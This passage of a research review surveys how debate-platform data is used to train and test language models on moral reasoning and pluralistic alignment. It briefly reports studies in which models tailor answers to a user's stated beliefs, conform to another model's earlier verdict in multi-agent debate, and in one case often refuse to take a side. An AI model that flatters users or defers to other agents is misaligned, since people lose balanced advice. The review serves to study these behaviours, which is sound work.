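Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, used Kialo data to build two reward models for their debating system, TreeDebater. They built both from a Llama model with three billion parameters and the impact votes that Durmus and colleagues had collected. One model takes a claim and a supporting claim and predicts whether Kialo users found the support impactful, of medium impact or not impactful. The other does the same for opposing claims.

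The models' accuracies were 0.67 for support and 0.72 for opposition. Wang and colleagues give no baseline, but always answering "impactful" would score about 0.58 on a test with the same mix of labels as the whole corpus, so the models learned something from the votes, but not much.

TreeDebater uses the scores to prepare. Before a debate it drafts possible claims, the opponent's likely replies and its own answers to those replies. It then rates each claim by working back from the end of the exchange:

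strength of a claim = its own impact score − γ × strength of the best reply to it

The factor γ discounts the strength of the opponent's best reply, because the opponent may not make it. Suppose γ is 0.5. A claim with an impact score of 0.9 whose best reply has a strength of 0.8 gets a final score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A claim with an impact score of 0.6 whose best reply has a strength of 0.1 gets 0.55, so TreeDebater ranks the second claim higher.

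These rewards favour claims that Kialo users would find weighty and an opponent would find hard to answer, whether or not the claims are true. If the most important moral point in a debate about torture has a powerful reply, the formula would steer the debater towards a less important point that nobody can rebut. This is good debating tactics, but moral inquiry requires people to examine the strongest considerations on both sides.

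The training data leaves out the claims that divided Kialo's voters, but the reward models still score such claims. TreeDebater also rates an answer to an objection by how well it supports the original claim, two steps up the tree, whereas Kialo's votes rate a claim only against the one directly above it.

TreeDebater persuaded audiences better than a rival system that used the same language models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 46% of votes in full debates shifted towards TreeDebater's side, compared with 13% for the rival. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 40% and 30%. The Gemini results come from only four topics and the DeepSeek results from only seven. How much the Kialo rewards contributed is unknown, because TreeDebater also had planning trees, simulated audience feedback and a tool that kept speeches to time. Wang and colleagues removed the planning trees in one test, but measured only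 how varied the debater's moves were. The rewards helped to choose what the language model would say in its speeches, but weren't used to train it.

### Predicting one commenter's verdict

A model that predicts only the majority verdict doesn't represent the people who disagreed. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) instead tried to predict each commenter's verdict on r/AmItheAsshole. They used 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people who had each given more than five. The model receives a post's title and information about the commenter, usually drawn from their past comments, and predicts "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole".

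The results depend on how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets. In a random division, both the story and the commenter in a test example may also appear in training, though not together. The team also ran one test using only commenters the model had never seen, and another using only stories it had never seen. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information about the commenter | Random division | New commenters | New stories |
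|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past comments | 86.1 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Sample of past comments, added to the title | 83.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| ID number only | 85.1 | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| None: always "not the asshole" | 70 | 70 | 71 |

A model given commenters' past writing predicted their verdicts with 86% accuracy, but the writing added less than two points, so the result is weak evidence that past writing reveals a person's moral outlook. The model given only an ID number, which contains no useful information about a new commenter, still got 84.3%. It had seen other people's verdicts on the same stories and learned how the crowd judged each one.

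On new stories, every method was less accurate than always answering "not the asshole". The models did slightly better than that baseline on F1, which gives the less common verdict equal weight, so they had learned something. They also had little information, because a title such as "not wanting to do household chores" leaves out almost everything a commenter would consider. Adding the full story raised accuracy slightly in early trials but lowered F1.

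Plepi and colleagues found that predictions were better for conflicts within families than for those between strangers or colleagues, and concluded that personal information about the commenter helps more when the people in conflict are close. But family conflicts may be easier to predict even without that information. The comparison doesn't include a version without it, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

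Another approach is to connect a commenter's verdicts with reasons. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) describes a model that receives a situation, a commenter's earlier comments and five rules of thumb, and uses the rules to explain that person's judgment. Many Social Chemistry situations have rules on only one side, so the researchers created opposing ones by changing words such as "okay" to their opposites. They studied the 30 most active commenters, so the model had plenty of text per person, but the findings show little about people who comment rarely.

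### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these projects shows whether debate data makes a model better at moral reasoning. Delphi and GPT-3 differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of training data, and the tests of TreeDebater and the Moral Debater measured persuasion. The Zurich experiment also measured persuasion, and its comparison of replies with and without fine-tuning on winning r/ChangeMyView comments involved different models.

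A proper test would take several copies of one current model and train each further on different text, keeping the amount of text and the settings the same.

| Extra training | What a comparison with the debate-trained copy would reveal |
|---|---|
| Moral debates | this is the debate-trained copy |
| None | whether the extra training changes anything |
| Ordinary forum posts | whether any informal text would do as well |
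| Debates about technology or sport | whether the moral content matters |
| Moral debates with the replies shuffled | whether it matters which argument answers which |

The most important control is the shuffled copy, which would be trained on the same sentences as the debate-trained copy, but with each objection placed under a claim it doesn't address. If the two copies did equally well, the model would have learned vocabulary and style from the debates but nothing from the exchange of reasons.

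All the copies would then answer moral questions that no website had published. Raters who didn't know which copy wrote an answer would judge how well it identifies and meets the strongest objection, similar to the expert ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected. The raters should hold different moral views, so that a copy can't do well just by sharing their conclusions. Researchers could also change details of a case. An answer about a broken promise shouldn't depend on the promiser's name, but it may well depend on whether the other person had released the promiser from the promise.

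The test would have to be fairly large. If raters accept 70% of one copy's answers and 75% of another's, researchers need about 1,250 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models.

Even this experiment would measure only the effect of additional debate data, since any current model's pretraining data already includes a great deal of Reddit. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to pretrain one model with forum debates and another without them. This is practical with small models, but they may be too poor at reasoning of any kind for the debates to make a visible difference.

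## What do tests built from debates show about models?

Researchers also use debates to test models without training them further. They give a model a question that people have already argued over and compare its essay, speech or verdict with what people wrote. In some tests the model produces arguments, and in others it responds to them, judges a conflict or analyses someone else's reasoning. Many of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores matter less now than what each test can and can't detect.

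### Producing arguments

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the range of arguments that people and models make. They used 61 forums from the magazine Boston Review and 195 debates from Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which invited writers answered one question in short essays. They had models from five companies write essays on the same questions.

A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances to overlap, so the researchers calculated how likely each argument was to be unique in a random sample of m arguments:

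chance of being unique = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the size of the group, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with this one, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of nine writers make the same argument, each one's argument has a C(7, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 35 ÷ 70 = 50% chance of being unique in a sample of five that includes it.

In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers agreed, while others wrote about religious purification, differences between cultures, or the advertisers who played on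 people's anxieties.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Editors tend to invite writers who will disagree, so nine people chosen at random might repeat one another more than nine invited writers would. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which hides any variation among those essays. But neither explains why models from five companies so often gave the same answer.

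Asking each model for a set of essays that were as different as possible raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. A typical model still found only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. All five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Between 40% and 52% of a model's arguments matched nothing in the human essays, which isn't necessarily a fault, since a handful of writers can't make every possible argument on a topic.

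The models' supporting reasons were repetitive too. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to use phrases such as "research indicates". The gap was also large in six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026. Most of these were too recent for three of the models to have trained on, so memorised debates don't seem to explain the results.

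Training on scores from automatic evaluators may push models further towards common arguments. Kim and colleagues ran six such evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to rate essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones. When a person and a model made the same main argument, one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rated the model's essay higher in every debate. Some arguments may be common because they are good, though, and the study didn't measure quality.

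Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, studied the values behind arguments in human and model-generated debates. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from ORCHID, a corpus of Chinese competitive debates. Four general models and one specialised debating system then generated debates on the same topics, with the same order of turns and roughly the same length. Software identified the premises and, for each one, divided a total weight of 1 among ten broad values from Schwartz's scheme. Averaging these weights gives a value profile for a turn, one side or a whole debate.

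Entropy measures how evenly a profile is spread:

H = −Σ P(v) × log P(v)

P(v) is value v's share of the weight, and the sum runs over all ten values. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 if one value has all the weight, 0.69 if two values share it equally, and 2.30 if all ten do.

| | Human debates | AI-generated debates |
|---|---|---|
| Values with at least 5% of the weight | 4.9 | 5.4–5.6 |
| Entropy of a single turn | 1.25 | 1.47–1.55 |
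| Entropy of one side's turns together | 1.54 | 1.59–1.76 |
| Entropy of the whole debate | 1.65 | 1.71–1.76 |

If the logarithms are natural, a human turn was as spread out as one divided equally among 3.5 values, and an AI turn as one divided equally among 4.3 to 4.7. The gap almost closes over a whole debate. This can happen because entropy over a whole debate also reflects variation between turns. For example, a debater who appeals only to security in one turn and only to fairness in the next has an entropy of 0 in each turn but 0.69 over both. A debater who appeals equally to security and fairness in every turn has an entropy of 0.69 throughout. The human debaters were closer to the first pattern, since their profiles changed more from turn to turn.

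Human judges noticed a similar difference. Li and colleagues had 120 members of university debate teams rate the debates without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GPT-5.4's debates slightly higher than the human ones for making values clear (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7). But when they compared a human debate with an AI-generated one, they judged the human debate more focused 74% of the time.

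The entropy figures depend on software that marks too many values. In a validation test, human annotators had not marked about a quarter of the values it found. If the software adds more of these false labels to polished AI prose, some of the extra spread comes from labeling errors. High entropy also isn't always a weakness, because an undecided listener may want to hear several considerations at once.

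One study found narrow arguments and the other broad values. Both findings could be true if models weigh every consideration, because they would then mention many values each time and reach much the same conclusion as one another. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Responding to arguments

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested whether arguments in a prompt change a model's stance. They used 107 issues from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of American controversies, from whether abortion should be legal to whether golf is a sport. Models took a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and another four on the ten that most divided the first five.

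All nine models changed their answers depending on the arguments they read, sometimes sharply. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, in every trial when it read only arguments against it. When the researchers added a single argument in favour, it opposed the law in 6.7% of trials. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials without arguments, but it never refused when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones.

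The researchers combined the results for each issue into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × change in stance, counting only reversals) ÷ 9

A reversal counts if the model's most common answer with arguments differs from its most common answer without them. A reversal has a weight of 1 if the arguments are one-sided, 2 if they are split three to one, and 3 if they are balanced. The five models tested on everything averaged between 5.2 and 7.1, which looks low for models that the researchers call open-minded.

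The formula explains much of this. A model might always start out fully in favour, adopt whichever side has more arguments, and keep its view when the arguments are balanced. It would then reverse in only two of the five situations and score 100 × (1 + 2) ÷ 9 = 33. If it started out almost evenly split, it would score about 17. To score 100, a model would have to reverse its view even after reading arguments that supported it, which would hardly show open-mindedness. The individual changes in stance are therefore more informative than the overall score.

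The test also contains no deliberately bad arguments, so a model that weighs reasons could change its answers as much as one that repeats whatever it has just read. Adding irrelevant or fallacious arguments would help to tell them apart, because only the second model's answers should change as much in response to bad arguments as to good ones.

A change of stance doesn't show whether a model can answer an argument. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having four fairly small models write counterarguments to 50 opinions from r/ChangeMyView. Three paid raters scored the counterarguments from 1 to 5. After training on the task, the best model, Mistral-22b, averaged 3.49 for opposing the post but only 2.67 for relevance. Without that training, it averaged 2.81 and 2.22.

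This difference barely showed in BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a reply's meaning is to that of a human reply. The score was 0.825 with the training and 0.791 without it. BERTScore also gives a good reply a lower score if it makes a different point from the human one, which is a serious flaw in a test of argument.

### Judging everyday conflicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge a story consistently. They collected 2,939 r/AmItheAsshole posts from early 2025, recent enough to reduce the risk of contamination, and had a language model alter them without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged each version. The researchers also changed the procedure on a smaller sample.

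| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: three identical runs | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
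| No instructions, so the model gives open-ended advice | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking the same question again. Retelling had a much larger effect, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to point of view. The table suggests another cause, because the first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts while keeping the narrator's point of view. In one example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The models may have learned to answer differently when a question sounds like a post on r/AmItheAsshole.

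Some persuasive cues backfired. Self-defence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator across all the stories. In one story, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with that sentence, three models blamed him. Blaming a defensive narrator more may be reasonable, so not every changed verdict is an error.

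The researchers also used entropy to find the stories most likely to produce unstable verdicts. They asked each model for 15 verdicts on the same story and scaled the entropy so that 0 means all the verdicts were the same and 1 means they were spread evenly across the five options. DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, about the score for one different verdict out of 15, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. Edits changed the verdict more often on stories with higher entropy, so the least stable cases are mostly the close ones.

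The claim that procedure matters more than any change to the story is less well supported. The procedural tests used equal numbers of stories from four types of verdict. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and these were the most stable, so the procedural sample has a larger share of verdicts that change easily. The 55% figure also relies on another model to turn advice into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

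Forced verdicts are a poor guide to the advice users get. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they were given just the story. In these open-ended answers, they often gave support or practical suggestions instead, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the procedure changed.

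In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate such stories with one another for up to four rounds. They used the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters. In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. In the other, they took turns, so the second speaker saw the first's verdict before giving its own.

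When models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28.2% and 41.2%. But when GPT-4.1 spoke second, it usually agreed with the first speaker. Nearly 90% of debates that Claude opened against GPT-4.1 ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 opened, only about 40% did, compared with 66% when neither model saw the other's answer.

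To separate these tendencies, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds of a verdict depend on

the model's usual preference + the story + inertia + conformity × number of matching verdicts

Inertia applies to a verdict if the model gave that verdict in the previous round. Conformity has separate values for verdicts from earlier rounds and from the current round. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

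| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | Another model's verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have given a verdict half the time, one earlier speaker giving that verdict would raise the probability to 9.2 ÷ 10.2, or 90%. Testing only the simultaneous format would suggest that GPT-4.1 resists changing its verdict, while testing only the sequential format would suggest that it readily follows other speakers. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have found the better answer. Models that agreed on a verdict also tended to appeal to similar values, but this doesn't show that shared values caused the agreement.

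### Analysing arguments

A model can also help identify what kind of argument someone is making. *EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) labels 686 arguments from 22 Kialo debates about ethics with eight common patterns of reasoning. For example, "Access to legal abortion improves the health and safety of pregnant people" is an argument from positive consequences. The claim that many people think it illegitimate to kill five people on a trolley track, even if those five have done terrible things, is an argument from values.

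Each pattern suggests ways to challenge an argument. If someone argues from an example, a critic can ask whether the example is typical. A model that recognised the pattern could suggest the right question, though the pattern alone doesn't show whether the argument is any good.

The best of six fine-tuned models from the BERT generation had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.08 for random guessing. When the models were tested on debates left out of their training data, the best score fell to 0.52. Some of the errors may be defensible readings. For instance, one argument against banning abortion is that the war on drugs is a good example of why prohibition fails, which is both an example and an analogy. Two human annotators reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

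Ajjour and colleagues tested argument analysis more widely, with 46 tasks from 33 older datasets. GPT-4.1 was the best of the 11 models they tested. Given four examples of each task, it averaged an F1 score of 0.66 for identifying perspectives, 0.60 for finding arguments and their parts, 0.56 for analysing reasoning, and 0.48 for assessing quality. The quality tasks include one that uses the Kialo revision data, in which the model chooses the better of two versions of a claim.

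The researchers conclude that argument quality is the hardest thing for models to assess. It is also among the hardest for people to agree on, so noisy labels may account for some of the low scores. The benchmark has no human scores on the same tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown. GPT-4.1 did much better at detecting personal attacks (0.87 without training), which are easier to define than a good argument.

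### Tests written by experts

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is one of two other tests that don't use crowds' arguments or votes. Its criteria were written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who produced 23,018 for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require an answer to mention a person who could be harmed or to explain a trade-off. Criteria are weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for an essential point, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's list. Language models helped write many of the dilemmas, so the situations are not always real.

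A model satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding the fault. Across 14 models, the average shares satisfied were:

| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying what matters morally | 52.7% |
| Giving useful guidance | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |

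The high score for avoiding harm is limited evidence of good reasoning, because a model can avoid many faults by writing very little. Comparisons between companies' models are also uncertain, because the researchers graded intermediate reasoning but usually had only summaries of it for closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9% of the criteria for weighing considerations, compared with 65.1% for the open model Qwen3-235B, but Gemini's summaries may have left out points that its full reasoning contained.

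These criteria are meant to reward good reasoning towards either conclusion. To check this, experts wrote strong answers on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest preference for one side. In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a named moral theory. They averaged 65.9% for Kant's duty-based ethics and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

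*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Models had to supply either the conclusion from an argument's premises or the premises from its conclusion. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51.

The researchers then asked whether these scores measured reasoning or the format of the answers. Models often listed several possible conclusions when only one counted as correct. A model that lists four, including the right one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Some models also split a statement such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves and got no credit for either.

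Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best instructions for each model, all five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 kept a clear lead. So format explains much, but not all, of the original result.

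Models supplied conclusions almost as well without the encyclopedia passage, and often better. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these famous arguments. That is plausible, but a model that reasons well should also be able to draw a conclusion from its premises without the passage. Testing models on newly written arguments would show whether they were remembering or reasoning. The test also has no human scores, and one language model generated all its reference arguments, which people then reviewed.

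### What each kind of test catches

Debate-based tests can reveal considerations that experts overlook. Two experts writing criteria for the debate about cleanliness might never think of religious purification, and a model's score would then be the same whether or not it raised the idea. Comparing the model's answer with the human essays does show when a model leaves it out. The experts behind *MOREBENCH* were 74% men, and 72% were from the United States or the United Kingdom, so expertise doesn't remove the cultural skew found in crowd data.

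Scoring answers against expert criteria can reveal bad reasoning behind a popular verdict. Suppose a model clears the man in the tea story because girlfriends should do as they are told. Its verdict would match that of any commenters who cleared him for better reasons, and a test that compared only verdicts would count it as correct. Graders using expert criteria could mark the model down for ignoring her right to decide for herself. They could also give credit to a model that reasoned carefully and disagreed with the crowd. The expert ratings of philosophical critiques similarly separate an argument's strength from its conclusion.

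But a test that accepts either conclusion can miss instability. A model might meet every criterion both when it clears the man and when it blames him, even if only the wording of the story changed. Researchers could catch this by grading the model's responses to both versions against the same criteria. If the verdict changed but the considerations stayed the same, the model would probably be weighing them differently in a close case. If the considerations changed too, the retelling would have affected which ones the model identified.

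## What can debate data say about aligning AI with many moral views?

When r/AmItheAsshole commenters disagree about whether someone behaved badly, a chatbot asked the same question needs a way to handle that disagreement. Pluralistic alignment means making a model respect several moral outlooks, not only the most common one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this, each of which needs different evidence. Debate platforms provide good evidence for one of them but poor evidence for the other two.

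### Three aims

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent of two who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but won't. Some people think the duty to the children comes first, and others think family should help family.

An Overton-pluralistic model would present both views and any other reasonable ones. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

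A steerable model adopts a particular view on request. If the parent asks how someone who puts duty to relatives first would see the matter, the model should answer as that person would, without reverting to its usual opinion.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of that population would excuse the parent, the model should excuse the parent about 60 times out of 100. Somebody has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues admit it's unclear which one a general chatbot should match.

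| Aim | Evidence it needs | What debate platforms offer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | a list of views that people hold or find defensible | many of the reasons on each side |
| Steerable | what people with the chosen outlook actually say | arguments sorted by side, and some debate.org profiles |
| Distributional | answers from a representative sample of a named population | votes and verdicts from whoever took part |

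A model can get better at one aim while getting worse at another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that a raw language model gives varied answers, but once developers turn it into an assistant, it tends to give one longer answer that combines several of them. An assistant that always gives the parent the same two-sided answer does well on the Overton aim but badly on the distributional one.

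### Listing the reasonable views

To score a model on the Overton aim, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest two measures:

coverage = views that both people and the model give ÷ all views that people give

validity = views that both people and the model give ÷ all views that the model gives

If people hold five views and a model lists four, three of which match, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity 3/4. Coverage alone would reward a model for padding its answer with positions that nobody holds.

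Kialo is a natural source for the list of human views because its moderators keep each point separate. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to expand each of 762 pro and con claims on 100 Kialo topics into five longer arguments, borrowing style and detail from related Reddit comments. It tests whether models can count the distinct opinions in a passage, match arguments to the original claims, and identify which side a mixed passage favours. Models tended to overcount the opinions, and they had trouble when writers conceded a point before rejecting it.

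This tests whether a model can tell views apart, which it needs to do before it can present them fairly, but not whether it would raise those views unprompted. The near-even split of claims (49% pro and 51% con) reflects Kialo's format, so the dataset doesn't show how common each view is.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when the aim is only to list views, how common each view is can greatly change a model's score. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members' average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

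They found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose a model's answer covers only the call for stricter laws, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which 5% held. The answer covers two of the six viewpoints (33%) but represents 66% of participants. A researcher using a Kialo page could calculate the share of viewpoints covered but not the share of people who hold them.

The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 when every viewpoint counted equally. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight represented it raised the score only to 0.69. The evidence on smaller viewpoints is weak because each question had about 60 participants, so a view held by 5% of them rests on roughly three people. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

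A model that scores well on neutral questions may do worse in a real conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims that people made in ordinary online discussions, and reports that models cover fewer of these claims once a user reveals their beliefs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that this undoes pluralism for the individual user, even if the model represents a population well on average. For example, someone who writes "I don't think I owe my brother anything" may never see the arguments that they do.

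Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. By their criteria, none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or social group. A model could therefore pass every existing Overton test while, for example, presenting one standard "religious view" and omitting the disagreements among religious people.

### Speaking for a chosen outlook

Steering is easy to mistake for success, because almost any instruction changes what a model writes. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the change brings the model closer to the real group:

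improvement = distance from the group before steering − distance from the group after steering

Suppose 60% of older people would blame the parent. A model blames the parent in 50% of its answers by default, and in 90% when asked to answer as an older person. Its distance from the older people's rate grows from 0.10 to 0.30, so the improvement is −0.20. The model moved in the right direction but overshot, exaggerating the group's tendency to blame the parent.

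To run this check, a researcher needs to know what the group thinks. Among the platforms, debate.org comes closest to providing this because it has user profiles. But its users chose to join a debating site, and a Christian who enjoys arguing with atheists online may not be typical of Christians. The platforms are better suited to steering a model toward a kind of reason than toward a group's views. If a user asks for the argument from duty to relatives, a model can draw on what it learned from people who made that argument, even if they don't represent any wider group.

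### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The Moral Dilemma Dataset, which Russo and colleagues built from r/AmItheAsshole, is the most ambitious attempt to use a debate platform for the distributional aim. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies, and kept only the verdicts "you're the asshole" and "not the asshole".

The researchers worried that models would remember the forum's habits or side with the narrator, so they had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's language. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling still looked like a post from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each.

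The retelling seems to have reduced flattery. With the original posts, the KL divergence between the models' and commenters' distributions was 0.12 when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator and more than 0.35 when over 90% blamed the narrator. A lower value means a closer match. With the retold stories, the values were 0.12 and 0.14.

Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers calculated

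gap = | share of people who found the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that did |

| Who answered | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All ten models, with their answers pooled | 0.22 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.23–0.25 |
| Three Claude models | 0.29–0.33 |
| Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and DBRX | 0.31–0.34 |
| Models told to answer as Reddit users of a given age, gender or political leaning | 0.27–0.29 |

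The gap was small when people agreed and grew as they disagreed more. It reached about 0.3 for the pooled answers and 0.34 for the OpenAI models on dilemmas where the larger side had only 50% to 60% of the judgments. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high. In the preprint of the same paper (Russo, Röttger et al., 2025), they also report that on the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

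In the preprint, 63% of verdicts clear the poster and 27% blame them, while the published paper reverses these figures. The preprint's version is more plausible, since r/AmItheAsshole users clear most posters, but the figures add up to only 90% even though the dataset has just two verdicts. This is probably a slip in the text that doesn't affect the gaps, but anyone who uses the file should check its labels first.

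### How much of the gap is chance?

Thirty-two people are a small sample, so even a perfect model would show some gap. Suppose a population is evenly split on a dilemma, and a model gives each verdict half the time. If 32 people and 32 model answers are independent draws, then

average gap from chance ≈ √(4p(1 − p) ÷ πn) = √(1 ÷ 32π) ≈ 0.10

where p is the share who approve and n is the number of judgments on each side. The reported gap of 0.3 is three times as large, so chance can't account for it.

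The formula assumes that commenters judge independently, which they don't if they read one another's verdicts. With a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts, 32 commenters would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the gap expected by chance would rise to about 0.16. That is still only about half the gap Russo and colleagues found.

The gap is real, but any model that tends to repeat itself will show the same increase as disagreement grows, however good its moral judgment is. For example, a program that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap equal to the minority's share, which averages about 0.05 on the clearest dilemmas and 0.45 on the most divided.

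The overall averages are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each of five levels of consensus, so the imaginary majority program would average 0.25, about the same as the OpenAI models. A program that reported an even split on every dilemma would also average 0.25, because it would do very well on divided cases and very badly on clear ones. On ordinary r/AmItheAsshole posts, where lopsided verdicts are probably more common, the majority program would do much better than the even-split one.

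Part of the gap may also come from the retelling, since commenters judged the original posts and models judged the retold versions. Russo and colleagues checked that 100 recruited people understood the two versions alike, with 86% to 92% agreement on the main facts, but didn't ask them for verdicts. Retelling changed many of the models' verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, and it might change people's too.

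### Fewer values, and a proposed remedy

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that models and people gave. Software identified the values in each explanation, and the team sorted them into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all value mentions in the models' explanations, while the ten most common in people's explanations made up 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

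Kim and colleagues found a similarly narrow range of arguments in model-written essays. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each human explanation of a dilemma usually came from a different person, while one model wrote many. A single commenter who explained the same case 32 times would also repeat themselves. But people who ask chatbots for advice do all get their explanations from the same few models.

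The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, works by changing the prompt:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across the whole dataset.
2. For each topic, draw a distribution of values that stays fairly close to those overall counts.
3. Sample a separate profile of values from that distribution for each answer the model will give.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma according to the profile.

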